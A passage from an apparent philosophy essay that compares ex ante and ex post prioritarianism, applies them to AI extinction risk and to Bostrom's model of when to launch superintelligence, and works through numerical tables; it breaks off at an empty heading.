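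At γ = 5, which gives still stronger priority to the worse off, a single baby is enough. Replacing one of the better-off adults with a baby raises the ex post number from 26 to about 93. With this much priority to the worse off, an ex post prioritarian's verdict may therefore depend almost entirely on how to count the death of a baby.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts that the youngest are worst off when they die. He finds it hard to believe that a 28-week fetus suffers a greater misfortune in dying than a teenager does. On his account, how bad a death is depends partly on the psychological links between the individual who dies and the person they would have become. These links are very weak before birth and still weak in early infancy.

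Adler doesn't rely on a theory of when death is bad for somebody, but he allows that events might count towards lifetime well-being only from a certain "age of integration". Prioritarians who accept this don't have to give a baby who dies the lowest level of lifetime well-being. They still have to count the deaths of older children, but these affect the ex post total much less. With −1/w, the death of a five-year-old whose lifetime well-being is about 6.7 counts about a seventh as much as the death of a baby at 1.

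### People who face both threats

Removing the extinction risk also helps disadvantaged people, who are a tenth of the population in the original 1,000-person example. With the square root function, benefits to them make up only about 6% of the value that either kind of prioritarian places on removing the risk. With −1/w, they make up 44% of that value for ex post prioritarians and 33% for ex ante prioritarians.

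The weight given to a disadvantaged person's safety also depends on when in life they are badly off. Hammitt and Treich show that past poverty increases the value of reducing someone's risk of dying under both versions of prioritarianism, because it lowers their lifetime well-being without reducing what they would lose by dying. But someone who will be poor in the future has less to lose, so ex post prioritarians and utilitarians put less value on their safety. For ex ante prioritarians, the effect could go either way, because the person's expected well-being is also lower, which gives them more priority.

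In Adler's example, Ellie and Frank are the same age and have had equally good lives so far, but Ellie has the better future. If they face the same risks, an ex post prioritarian values Ellie's safety more than Frank's, however much priority the worse off get. Adler finds this troubling. To add some numbers, suppose both would have a lifetime wellbeing of 25 if they died now, while Ellie would reach 100 and Frank 50 if they survived. If a lifetime wellbeing of w has a value of −1/w, an ex post prioritarian values Ellie's safety one and a half times as much as Frank's. If the risk is small, an ex ante prioritarian values Frank's safety a third more than Ellie's.

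The ex ante preference for Frank disappears if both are certain to die without help and we can save only one. Saving Ellie leaves one person at 100 and one at 25, while saving Frank leaves one at 50 and one at 25. Anyone who treats people impartially and thinks an outcome is better when someone is better off and nobody is worse off has to save Ellie.

An AI harm that lowers someone's future well-being can therefore change how much it matters to protect them from extinction. For example, a disadvantaged person might have a well-being level of 25 if neither the AI harm nor a catastrophe affected them, and 4 if a catastrophe killed them. The table, an added illustration, shows the value of removing a 1% extinction risk for this person, with the value set at 100 if they face no other threat. In the second column, AI will also lower their level to 9 if they survive. In the third, they face a separate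 20% risk of death.

| | No other threat | Certain AI harm | Separate 20% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 24 | 80 |
| Ex post, square root | 100 | 33 | 80 |
| Ex ante, square root | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Ex post, −1/w | 100 | 66 | 80 |
| Ex ante, −1/w | 100 | 183 | 116 |

Because of the AI harm, extinction would take only 5 units from this person instead of 21. Utilitarians and ex post prioritarians therefore put less value on removing their extinction risk, as do ex ante prioritarians who use the square root. Ex ante prioritarians who use −1/w put more value on it, because the harm lowers the person's expected wellbeing so much that the extra priority outweighs the smaller loss.

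The separate risk of death has a similar effect. The person might have died anyway, so removing the 1% extinction risk raises their chance of survival by only 0.8 of a percentage point. Utilitarians and ex post prioritarians therefore reduce the value of removing it by a fifth. Ex ante prioritarians also give extra weight to the person because their prospects are poorer. This offsets part of the reduction with the square root and more than all of it with −1/w.

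## Which version is better supported by argument?

No prioritarian can accept both of two appealing principles, and ex ante and ex post prioritarians disagree about which to give up. The first, ex ante Pareto, is that we should prefer an option that gives every person higher expected well-being. The second, which Adler calls Dominance, is that we should prefer one policy to another if every outcome it might have is better than every outcome the other might have.

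Ava and Barry can each expect more from the risky policy, which would leave one at 81 and the other at 25, than from the safe policy, which would leave both at 50. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours the risky policy. But if an outcome's score is the sum of the square roots of their wellbeing, both possible outcomes of the risky policy score lower than the safe outcome, so Dominance favours the safe policy. Ex ante prioritarians give up Dominance to keep ex ante Pareto, and ex post prioritarians do the reverse.

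Adler notes that the same conflict arises for any view on which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the outcome. Utilitarians can accept both principles, but only because they are indifferent to such transfers.

### Can it be right to lower everyone's expectations?

Gustafsson illustrates the case against ex post prioritarianism with a single person. Alice can have a well-being of 1 for certain, or she can face an even chance of 1 − δ or 1 + δ + ε, where δ and ε are positive. The gamble gives her a higher expected well-being, 1 + ε/2. But because g flattens, we can always find values of δ and ε for which:

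g(1) − g(1 − δ) > g(1 + δ + ε) − g(1)

The possible loss then counts for more than the slightly larger possible gain, so an ex post prioritarian chooses the certain level. For example, if the priority function is the square root, they would choose a certain 100 for Alice over an even chance of 64 or 140, even though the gamble averages 102. The same can happen with every priority function.

Prioritarians might reply that they accept lower expectations to get a more equal result. But Gustafsson reports a 2015 counterexample by Toby Ord, which shows that ex post prioritarians can favour an option that lowers everyone's expectations and increases inequality, both in people's prospects and in the outcome.

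For example, suppose a gamble would leave two people both at a wellbeing of 81 or both at 25, with equal probability, while the alternative would give one of them 52 for certain and the other 49. The gamble gives each person an expectation of 53 and keeps them equal whatever happens. An ex post prioritarian who adds the square roots of each person's wellbeing gives the gamble an expected score of 14 and the alternative about 14.2, so they choose the option that gives both people worse prospects and makes them unequal.

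### One person at risk, or two?

The objection seems strongest when only one person is affected, because nobody else could benefit from the choice. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, imagine a person who will develop either a slight impairment or a very severe one, with equal probability. A stranger has to choose in advance between a treatment that helps only if the impairment is slight and one that helps only if it is very severe. Both treatments have the same expected value for the person.

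Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger may be indifferent between the treatments, as the person would be. They contrast this case with a group in which half the people will develop the slight impairment and half the very severe one. Here the stranger should favour the treatment for the very severe impairment, because the other treatment would benefit some people at the expense of others who are much worse off. Ex post prioritarians favour treating the very severe impairment in both cases, so they seem to miss the difference between a risk faced by one person and a conflict between different people's interests.

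Like Adler's defence of counting whole lives, this argument appeals to the separateness of persons. If the same person stands to gain or lose, it seems reasonable to decide on grounds of prudence. *Equality versus Priority*, also by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, describes the requirement as respect for both "the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons".

Ex ante prioritarians can meet much of this requirement, because they give priority to the worse off only when comparing different people. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, by Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, contrasts a case in which one person faces both a risk of a burden and a chance of a benefit with a case involving two people, one of whom faces only the risk.

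Suppose prioritarians measure the value of a person's wellbeing by its square root, and a lone person at 50 has an even chance of falling to 20 or rising to 85. An ex ante prioritarian accepts this gamble because it raises the person's expected wellbeing to 52.5. Now suppose there are two people at 50. One has an even chance of falling to 20, the other has an even chance of rising to 85, and each otherwise stays at 50. An ex ante prioritarian rejects this gamble because the square roots of their expected wellbeing, 35 and 67.5, add up to 14.13, slightly less than the 14.14 from leaving both people at 50. An ex post prioritarian rejects the gamble in both cases.

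Otsuka and Voorhoeve favour egalitarian views. Otsuka gives part of the reason in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), which objects that prioritarians ignore both justifications based on a person's own prudence and whether people's claims compete. In one of Otsuka's cases, one of two people will develop the very severe impairment and the other will develop the slight one, but it isn't known who will develop which. Treating the slight impairment does somewhat more good, so it gives both people better prospects. Yet it also guarantees that the person with the very severe impairment will go without help while the better-off person receives it.

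### Parfit's reply

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, used a similar pair of cases to defend the ex post answer. We can raise a badly off person from 10 to 20 or a well-off person from 80 to 91, but we may not know who is badly off. The table shows whom we would help under each view. The first three rows follow Parfit's cases, and the last applies the same figures to one person. Both prioritarian columns use the square root.

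| What we know | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is badly off and Ted is well off | Well off | Badly off | Badly off |
| One is badly off and the other well off, but we don't know which is which | Well off | Badly off | Well off |
| Both are badly off or both are well off, with equal probability | Well off | Badly off | Well off |
| Tom is alone, and is badly off or well off with equal probability | Well off | Badly off | Well off |

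In the second row, helping whoever is well off gives Tom and Ted an expectation of 50.5 each, compared with 50 if we help whoever is badly off. Parfit denies that we must therefore help the well-off person. In his view, the rule that we should never make everyone's prospects worse may seem obvious because we confuse worsening everyone's prospects with actually making everyone worse off. If we help the well-off person, we know that the badly off person will lose by our choice. We don't know whether that person is Tom or Ted, but Parfit thinks this is morally irrelevant.

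This is a good reply to the objection in the second row, but it doesn't work in the third, where Tom and Ted are either both badly off or both well off. If we choose the benefit for the well off, both lose if they are badly off and both gain if they are well off, so neither loses for the other to gain. Parfit still favours the benefit for the badly off, because people would receive it when they needed it most. But that is the prioritarian idea itself, so it gives no further reason to apply the idea to a risk that people share.

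Parfit adds that egalitarians should make the same choice in the third row. Most other people are at 50, so if Tom and Ted are badly off, helping them reduces the gap between them and everyone else.

The table also shows that Otsuka's objection about competing claims applies to both ex ante and ex post prioritarians. Tom and Ted have conflicting interests only in the second row, but both kinds of prioritarian treat the second and third rows alike. An ex ante prioritarian would help the well-off person in both rows, and an ex post prioritarian would help the badly off person in both.

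Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) defends prioritarianism against Otsuka and Voorhoeve and denies that our intuitions about one-person cases refute it. A prioritarian who rejects those intuitions should still be able to explain why morality recommends more caution on a person's behalf than prudence does.

### Why be more cautious than prudence?

Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Parfit credits with first noticing the conflict between priority and expected benefit, explains it by arguing that the extra weight for the worse off belongs to moral evaluation, not to prudence. A gamble can then be better for everyone who faces it and still be morally worse. Despite its title, Rabinowicz's *Prioritarianism for Prospects* defends ex post rather than ex ante prioritarianism. According to McCarthy, Rabinowicz bases the extra weight on the separateness of persons, so ex ante and ex post prioritarians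 appeal to the same idea.

It is less clear how the separateness of persons could matter when there is only one person, but McCarthy tries to explain how it could. Suppose a person can either have a middling life for certain or gamble between a good life and a bad one, and the two options are equally good for them. Before the gamble, the chance of the good life makes up for the risk of the bad one, because both belong to the same person. But if the gamble goes wrong, they have to live the bad life, and the good life they might have had does nothing to improve it. Someone responsible for this person might therefore give extra weight to avoiding the bad life, just as they would if the two lives belonged to different people.

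McCarthy ends up rejecting the argument. Saying that the chance of a good life "makes up for" the risk only restates the claim that the gamble is as good for the person as the certain life. It doesn't explain why the two are equally good, so it gives us no reason to rank them differently when we ask what is morally best.

McCarthy also thinks that Parfit's defence of caution in one-person cases would work equally well in reverse, since the gamble might turn out better than the certain life as well as worse. To justify extra caution, we need an argument for giving the bad possibility more weight than prudence already does. An ex post prioritarian could say that it is more urgent to help someone who is badly off, but a critic who rejects the view in one-person cases is unlikely to accept this as a premise.

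### Is it a disagreement about well-being?

McCarthy also objects that, when only one person exists, it is hard to understand what somebody means by saying that an option is best for that person but worse overall. We normally suppose that, other things being equal, we ought to do what is best for the only person our choice affects. McCarthy therefore proposes that, in one-person cases, philosophers treat "better for that person" and "better overall" as the same by definition.

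He supports the proposal with a mathematical result. For any ranking of policies that an ex post prioritarian defends, a utilitarian can defend the same ranking by taking a different view of which gambles are good for people. For example, suppose we compare directly how good three lives are and assign them levels of 25, 49 and 81. Suppose we also think that an even chance of 25 or 81 is as good for a person as a certain 49. A scale built from judgements about gambles could then give the three lives the values 5, 7 and 9. A utilitarian who adds up those values gets the same totals as an ex post prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the original levels.

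McCarthy concludes that the ex post version adds complexity without producing any new ranking of policies. He suspects people find it attractive because they mix two scales. They compare the sizes of benefits directly, on a scale where caution seems sensible, and then apply that caution again on a scale that already includes it.

Hilary Greaves's *Antiprioritarianism* (2015) makes a related argument. If the units of well-being come from choices between gambles, the intuition that we should favour the worse off doesn't support giving extra weight to those units, because it isn't an intuition about gambles. This is a problem for ex ante prioritarians too, since they apply g to expectations measured in the same units.

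But McCarthy's objection about one-person cases doesn't apply to ex ante prioritarians, who always choose what is best for a lone person in expectation. McCarthy introduced the labels "ex ante prioritarianism" and "ex post prioritarianism", but he now regards them as a mistake. He thinks only the ex post view should be called prioritarianism, and that the ex ante view is a form of egalitarianism about prospects.

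Adler defends ex post prioritarianism against such objections by basing the well-being scale on the preferences of ideally rational people and treating the extra weight for the worse off as a separate moral claim. McCarthy replies that this assumes the distinction in dispute. He also asks what an ideally rational prioritarian would prefer if nobody else existed, since they might prefer an option that was worse for themselves.

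Prioritarians don't have to accept McCarthy's proposal. He describes it as a convention worth adopting rather than a discovery about what "better" means, and simplicity is only one reason to adopt a convention. But the objection shows how important the choice of well-being scale is. An ex post prioritarian who bases the scale on gambles has to add moral caution to whatever caution people already have on their own behalf.

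### Choosing what is certain to be worse

Ex ante prioritarians face a different problem. They can choose a policy even though every outcome it might have is worse by their own standard. A simple case, of a kind the economist Peter Diamond discussed in 1967, shows how. Ava and Barry have equal claims to a treatment that would leave one of them at 81 and the other at 25. We can give it to Ava, or we can toss a coin and give it to her only if the coin lands heads.

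If the coin lands heads, the two policies have the same result. If it lands tails, they differ only in whether Ava or Barry gets the treatment, which makes no moral difference to someone impartial between them. According to the sure-thing principle, results that two policies share shouldn't affect how we rank them, so the policies are equally good. But an ex ante prioritarian who uses square roots scores the coin toss at 14.56 and the direct gift to Ava at 14.

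Many people would also prefer the coin toss, because it gives Barry a chance. This suggests that breaking the sure-thing principle isn't always a mistake. But ex ante prioritarians would toss the coin even if doing so made the outcome worse. Suppose the delay left the winner at 80 instead of 81. The coin toss would still score 14.49. An ex ante prioritarian would prefer the toss as long as the winner ended up above 73, even though one person would certainly end up at 25 and the other would be worse off than Ava could have been.

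Adler thinks that nobody who judges policies by their consequences should accept this. If we knew exactly what each policy would lead to, we would choose the one with the better outcome. Adler sees no reason to choose differently when we know which policy will have the better outcome but not every detail, such as who will benefit.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve developed a similar argument in *Decide as You Would with Full Information*. They imagine an adviser who shares our values and knows everything that will happen. If we can already tell what the adviser would recommend, we should do it. In the original choice between the risky and safe policies, the adviser would know which of Ava and Barry would end up at 25. Either way, an adviser who used square roots would recommend the safe policy. An ex ante prioritarian who chooses the risky policy therefore goes against advice they can predict.

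Defenders of ex ante Pareto can again reply that it matters whether a person had a chance. This reply is more convincing when we have tossed a coin to treat people fairly than when the chance reflects only our ignorance.

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, defend the ex post approach for lawmakers who care about inequality. They compare two policies for Janet and John, who start out equally well off. The first raises the well-being of both by 400. The second raises the well-being of only one of them by 900, with each equally likely to benefit. The second policy offers them equal prospects and a larger expected gain, but it is certain to leave one of them 900 ahead of the other.

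Adler and Sanchirico argue that anyone who judges policies solely by people's well-being, and who cares about inequality, should take that certainty into account. They accept that this sometimes means choosing a policy that lowers everyone's expected well-being. How often it does depends on the priority function and on people's starting levels. If Janet and John both start at 100, an ex post prioritarian whose priority function is the square root chooses the certain policy, by 44.7 to 41.6. If they both start at 10,000, the same person chooses the uncertain policy, because the square root function is almost straight at that level.

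The argument fits decisions about new technology. Adler and Sanchirico mention a vaccine that protects most people but kills the few who react badly to it. Before anyone takes it, the vaccine may improve everyone's prospects. An ex post prioritarian can still approve it, but only if the benefits outweigh the deaths when the people who die are given extra weight.

### Plans that are worse for everyone

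Even if we value people's prospects above all, ex ante prioritarianism may not protect those prospects. Gustafsson argues that it can recommend a series of choices that gives everyone worse prospects than another series would.

His example involves Alice and Bob. We have added the figures, setting δ = 36 and ε = 4 on a scale where the safe level is 100. We toss a fair coin, see how it lands, and then either give Alice and Bob 100 each or choose an unequal option. After heads, the unequal option gives Alice 140 and Bob 64. After tails, it gives Alice 64 and Bob 140. The table shows what each of the four possible plans is worth before the coin lands.

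| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal option whatever happens | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Unequal option only after heads | 120 | 82 | 20.01 |
| Unequal option only after tails | 82 | 120 | 20.01 |
| Unequal option whatever happens | 102 | 102 | 20.20 |

Before the coin lands, an ex ante prioritarian prefers the last plan, which gives Alice and Bob better prospects than the first plan does. But once the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains. The equal option scores 20 and the unequal option scores 19.83, so an ex ante prioritarian chooses the equal option after either heads or tails. These choices give Alice and Bob an expectation of 100 each, when they could have had 102.

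Gustafsson argues that the better plan was available even though we could predict that we wouldn't carry it out. His reason is that we wouldn't carry it out only because we would be following ex ante prioritarianism, which is the view we are trying to assess. He also rejects the objection that the plan was unavailable because we can't intend to do what we know we won't do. He thinks we can form such an intention, though doing so may be irrational.

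Ex post prioritarians also choose the equal option after either result, so they lower Alice's and Bob's expectations too. Gustafsson considers this a problem for all prioritarians. But it is more awkward for ex ante prioritarians, because respect for people's expectations was supposed to be their advantage. And ex post prioritarians don't change their minds. Before the toss, they already score the last plan at 19.83 and the first at 20.

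### Could ex ante prioritarians stick to the plan?

An ex ante prioritarian could avoid the problem by being "resolute", which means following the plan that looked best at some earlier point rather than judging each choice afresh. If that point is just before the coin toss, they choose the unequal option whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so give Alice and Bob the better prospects.

Gustafsson objects that the choice of starting point is arbitrary. We could start at the coin toss or many years before it, and the best plan might differ. One suggestion is to start from the first choice each decision-maker ever faced. But suppose that if the coin lands heads, Alice will decide, and if it lands tails, Bob will, and neither has made a choice before. Each then starts after the coin has landed. Both choose the equal option, and their joint plan again leaves them with worse prospects than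 they could have had.

We could avoid that by calculating everyone's expected well-being from the beginning of time. But most people might never have existed, and it is doubtful whether we can assign a level of well-being to someone who never lives. Without one, we can't do the calculation.

A resolute ex ante prioritarian also has to abandon the worse off even when no uncertainty is left. After the coin lands heads, they take 36 units from Bob so that Alice, who will be much better off than he is, can gain 40. Prioritarians are supposed to think that Bob's loss matters more than Alice's gain in such a case, and it doesn't help him now that the coin could have landed tails.

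One practical way out would be to bind ourselves to the better plan before the toss, so that we couldn't depart from it later. But Gustafsson's example contains no such option, and governments often can't bind their successors. So the repair either depends on an opportunity that may not exist or requires us to ignore a known loss to a worse-off person.

### Which arguments apply to extinction?

Most of the arguments against ex ante prioritarianism depend on uncertainty about who will lose. They don't arise when everyone is equally well off and will share the same outcome. In that case, no policy can unfairly deny someone a chance, and new information can't reveal that one person will lose so that another can gain. An ex ante prioritarian then prefers whichever policy gives people the higher expected well-being, just as a utilitarian does.

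Ex post prioritarians, by contrast, can still favour an option that lowers everyone's expected wellbeing. As an added illustration, suppose everyone is at 100 and faces a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would leave them at 25. Each person's expected wellbeing is 99.25. Removing the risk would lower everyone by 0.9 units, to a certain 99.1, which is below that expectation. An ex post prioritarian who uses square roots would still approve, because the certain level scores 9.955 per person and the risky option scores 9.95. They would accept any reduction up to almost 1 unit each. With −1/w, they would accept a reduction of up to 2.9 units, nearly four times the expected loss of 0.75 from the risk.

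Parfit's reply about Tom and Ted's opposite fates doesn't help here, because refusing the extra burden doesn't sacrifice a badly off person for the sake of a well-off one. There is also no group of other people at 50, as there was when Tom and Ted shared one fate, because everyone alive faces the same catastrophe. The case for accepting the extra burden must therefore rest on the claim that we should be more cautious on each person's behalf than prudence recommends, which is the claim McCarthy objects to.

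The appeal to full information doesn't settle the choice either. The fully informed adviser would tell us to pay if a catastrophe were coming and to save our money if not. We don't know whether one is coming, so we can't predict the advice.

Adler thinks ex ante Pareto is open to doubt even when people share one fate, because it can require a gamble that will almost certainly be worse for everyone. Suppose the choice is between a certain level of 50 for everyone and a gamble with a 1% chance that everyone reaches 4,011 and a 99% chance that everyone is at 10. The gamble's expected level is 50.01, so ex ante Pareto favours it. Many people would find the gamble reckless, but on a scale based on judgements about gambles, a life at 4,011 is by definition good enough to justify those odds for the person taking them. Someone who thinks no life could be that good should deny that the case is possible,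 rather than reject Pareto.

When the present harm of AI is also at stake, people's interests conflict, so ex ante Pareto doesn't favor either option. In the 1,000-person example, removing the extinction risk gives better prospects to everyone except the 20 victims, who do better if the government prevents the harm instead. If the government knows only that the victims will come from the 100 disadvantaged people, removing the risk is worse in expectation for all 100 and better for the other 900. An ex ante prioritarian therefore can't accuse an ex post prioritarian of ignoring what everyone would prefer.

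Full information would not give a predictable answer in this example either, because an adviser who knew no catastrophe was coming would protect the victims, and one who knew it was coming would remove the risk. But if the government learned only who the victims were, an ex ante prioritarian who uses square roots would switch to protecting them, whoever they turned out to be. This foreseeable reversal is a good reason to give the present harm its ex post weight of 40 rather than its ex ante weight of 33.1.

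The arguments therefore support different versions for different parts of the same choice, with the ex post weight for a harm that will certainly strike someone and the ex ante weight of about 35.9 for a catastrophe that everyone would share. Combining the two would protect the 20 whether or not their identities were known. Fleurbaey's method of equally distributed equivalents comes close to this combination and also protects the 20 in both cases. But Adler shows that, because the method is sensitive to people whom neither policy affects, it can also lead us to go against advice we could have predicted.

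## Should an AI gamble be taken if it improves everyone's prospects?

In the examples so far, the only thing lost by removing the extinction risk was the chance to prevent a present harm. But if the only way to avoid the risk is to delay advanced AI or give it up, people also lose whatever good that AI would have done them. Some of that good might have gone to the badly off.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people now alive could have reason to accept a very large risk for such benefits. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom was one of the first to warn that it might wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it might. But about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness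 rather than to Russian roulette.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

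(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If everybody has these prospects and every year adds equally to well-being, launching raises each person's expected well-being, so ex ante Pareto favours it.

The result depends on how much people stand to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would be 67% if life also became twice as good, and 93% if life became ten times as good.

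This first model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the yearly rate at which the risk shrinks. His formula for the best date amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to:

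(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this level is about 18.6%. A 20% risk would fall to it in eight months and a 50% risk in 9.4 years. If the risk started at 5%, it would be best to launch at once.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then test it directly. Many of his later models therefore recommend an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

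He adds that the models don't support any particular policy on their own. A badly run pause could come too early, move the work to less careful developers or become permanent. The models also leave out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Why would priority to the worse off favour speed?

The best time to launch depends on how long a person has left to live. To add our own illustration, we can put other life expectancies into Bostrom's rule. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 60 years left would do best to wait nearly 13 years for a safer launch, and someone with ten years left about four months. Someone with five years left should want to launch immediately.

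Poverty and misery have a similar effect. A person whose life is going badly gives up less by dying now and may gain more if superintelligence makes everybody's life good. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He argues that if policy gives their interests extra weight, the best launch date for society is earlier, partly because they have "less to lose and more to gain" from the gamble.

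Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less reason to wait before taking the gamble than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, which favors waiting, but he thinks their shorter lives outweigh this. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in the average number of years people have left is much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more.

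Bostrom considers four ways in which length of life might affect how well off someone is.

| What makes a person better off | Who counts as worse off | Effect of priority on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Pulls it later |
| More years in total | People whose lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
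| More years up to about 70 | People not yet sure of reaching 70 | Much later |

He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old has had fewer years so far, but that doesn't seem to give the child a stronger claim. Counting total years explains why, since the dose would extend either life from 30 years to 50.

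Expected total lifespan also does not simply rise or fall with age. In rich countries, if life expectancy keeps rising, the people with the shortest expected total lives are those now around 80, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everybody. In poor countries, high infant mortality means that newborns also have short expected lives. Bostrom does not work out the overall effect.

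He calls the fourth measure the "full cup", because on this view a life is full at about 70 and later years add little. He thinks people find it attractive because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but it can't be used to estimate what a 900th year would be worth.

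Even if extra years stopped adding to well-being at some age, not every badly off person would want superintelligence delayed. As an added illustration, suppose that age were 70 and superintelligence didn't make life any better. A 30-year-old who would reach 70 anyway would have no reason to accept any extinction risk. One who would otherwise die at 35 would stand to gain 35 years, and could accept a risk of up to 87.5% without lowering their expected well-being.

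### Weighting people by the life they would otherwise have

On each of these measures, Bostrom identifies the worse off by what people can expect if nobody builds superintelligence. He then gives extra weight to how the launch would change the prospects of the worse off. This is close to ex ante prioritarianism, which holds that the value of a small improvement in someone's prospects depends on their expected well-being.

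But the launch changes people's expectations so much that even an ex ante prioritarian has to consider their prospects both with and without it. An ex post prioritarian also has to consider how badly off people would be if the launch went wrong. In Bostrom's weighting, a healthy 30-year-old who would live to 70 is fairly fortunate. If the launch kills that person at 30, they have a shorter life than the sick 30-year-old who would have died at 35.

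The next calculations are added illustrations. They measure well-being by years of life, counted over the whole life. Everyone is 30, so a failed launch leaves them with 30 years and a successful one leaves them with 1,430. Let D be the age at which they would otherwise die. Ex post prioritarians accept any risk below:

(g(1,430) − g(D)) / (g(1,430) − g(30))

The numerator is what a person gains if the launch succeeds, and the denominator is the difference between success and failure. Ex ante prioritarians agree with utilitarians here because everyone is in the same position. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for a population in which everyone would die at 70 and for one in which everyone would die at 35.

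| | Everyone would die at 70 | Everyone would die at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 97% | 99.6% |
| Ex ante, any strength of priority | 97% | 99.6% |
| Ex post, square root | 91% | 99% |
| Ex post, logarithm | 78% | 96% |
| Ex post, −1/w | 42% | 85% |
| Ex post, γ = 5 | 3% | 54% |

On either version, Bostrom is right that people with worse prospects can accept more risk. But on the ex post version, giving stronger priority to the worse off lowers the acceptable risk for both populations. With −1/w, even an endless life could not justify a risk above 43% for people who would otherwise reach 70, because the difference between dying at 30 and dying at 70 counts for more than all the years after 70. With the logarithm, a longer life always justifies more risk, but a million extra years would raise the limit only from 78% to 92%.

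Bostrom's claim is about gambles that better-off and worse-off people share. Suppose half of the 30-year-olds would die at 70 and the other half at 35.

| Priority function | Highest acceptable risk, ex ante | Highest acceptable risk, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Square root | 98.5% | 95% |
| Logarithm | 98.6% | 87% |
| −1/w | 98.8% | 64% |

Giving stronger priority to the worse off raises the acceptable risk on the ex ante version and lowers it on the ex post version. Ex ante prioritarians give more weight to the half who would die at 35, who gain most from the gamble. Ex post prioritarians also give these people more weight, but they give a great deal of weight to everyone a failed launch would kill at 30 as well. So in this example, priority to the worse off favours faster AI only on the ex ante version.

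The effect on timing is similar. We can keep Bostrom's death rates and his assumption that the risk falls by a tenth each year, but have ex post prioritarians score the whole lives of people who are now 30. If the risk starts at 20%, they would wait 1.3 years with the logarithm and 2.8 years with −1/w, while utilitarians and ex ante prioritarians would wait eight months. If it starts at 50%, ex post prioritarians would wait 9.9 and 11.1 years, and the other two groups would wait 9.4.

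Ex post prioritarianism is even more cautious when children are included. With the function −1/w, the limit is 13% for a 10-year-old who would live to 75 and 80% for a 65-year-old who would live to 80. If a population has equal numbers of these children, these older people and 30-year-olds who would die at 70, and the gamble turns out the same way for everyone, ex post prioritarians accept a risk of at most 26%, while ex ante prioritarians using the same function accept about 97%.

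In Bostrom's example of the single dose, both patients would die at 30 without the treatment, so it makes no difference that the child has lived fewer years so far. In an AI catastrophe, however, people would die at whatever age they had reached, so the years they had already lived would be all they ever got. A lifetime prioritarian who uses the ex post version therefore has to count those years, even after rejecting them as a general measure of who is worse off.

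### Is this only a dislike of risk?

Bostrom has a separate result that looks like the ex post one. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He therefore also considers people for whom each further year of life is worth less than the one before. The value of their remaining years has a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, which means that it rises with the number of years to the power of 0.74. (He first discounts distant years and adjusts for how good they are.)

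Greater curvature makes the best delay before launch longer. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the case where the risk falls by a tenth each year, life after a successful launch is twice as good, and people discount later years by 3% a year.

| Curvature | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6.7 years |
| 0.15 | 1.8 months | 7.7 years |
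| 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 0.35 | 1.9 years | 9.0 years |

The arithmetic resembles ex post prioritarianism because both apply a flattening function to the results of success and failure before averaging them. But curvature describes how much a long life is worth to the person who lives it, which both a utilitarian and a person deciding alone have to take into account. The priority function describes how much a gain matters morally, given its size for that person.

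Bostrom also distinguishes curvature from priority, and treats them as separate reasons for giving a year of life to someone who would die young. In his paper, however, curvature delays the launch date and priority brings it forward. Under ex post prioritarianism, both can delay it.

We can combine the two by applying the power of 0.74 to the whole lives of the 30-year-olds who would otherwise die at 70. The highest risk an ex ante prioritarian would accept then falls from 97% to 95%. With −1/w, the ex post limit rises from 42% to 51%. If later years are worth less to people, dying at 30 deprives them of a smaller share of the well-being they would have had by living to 70, so the victims of a failed launch are comparatively less badly off. Caution on one's own behalf and priority to the worse off therefore don't always reinforce each other.

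### What critics replied

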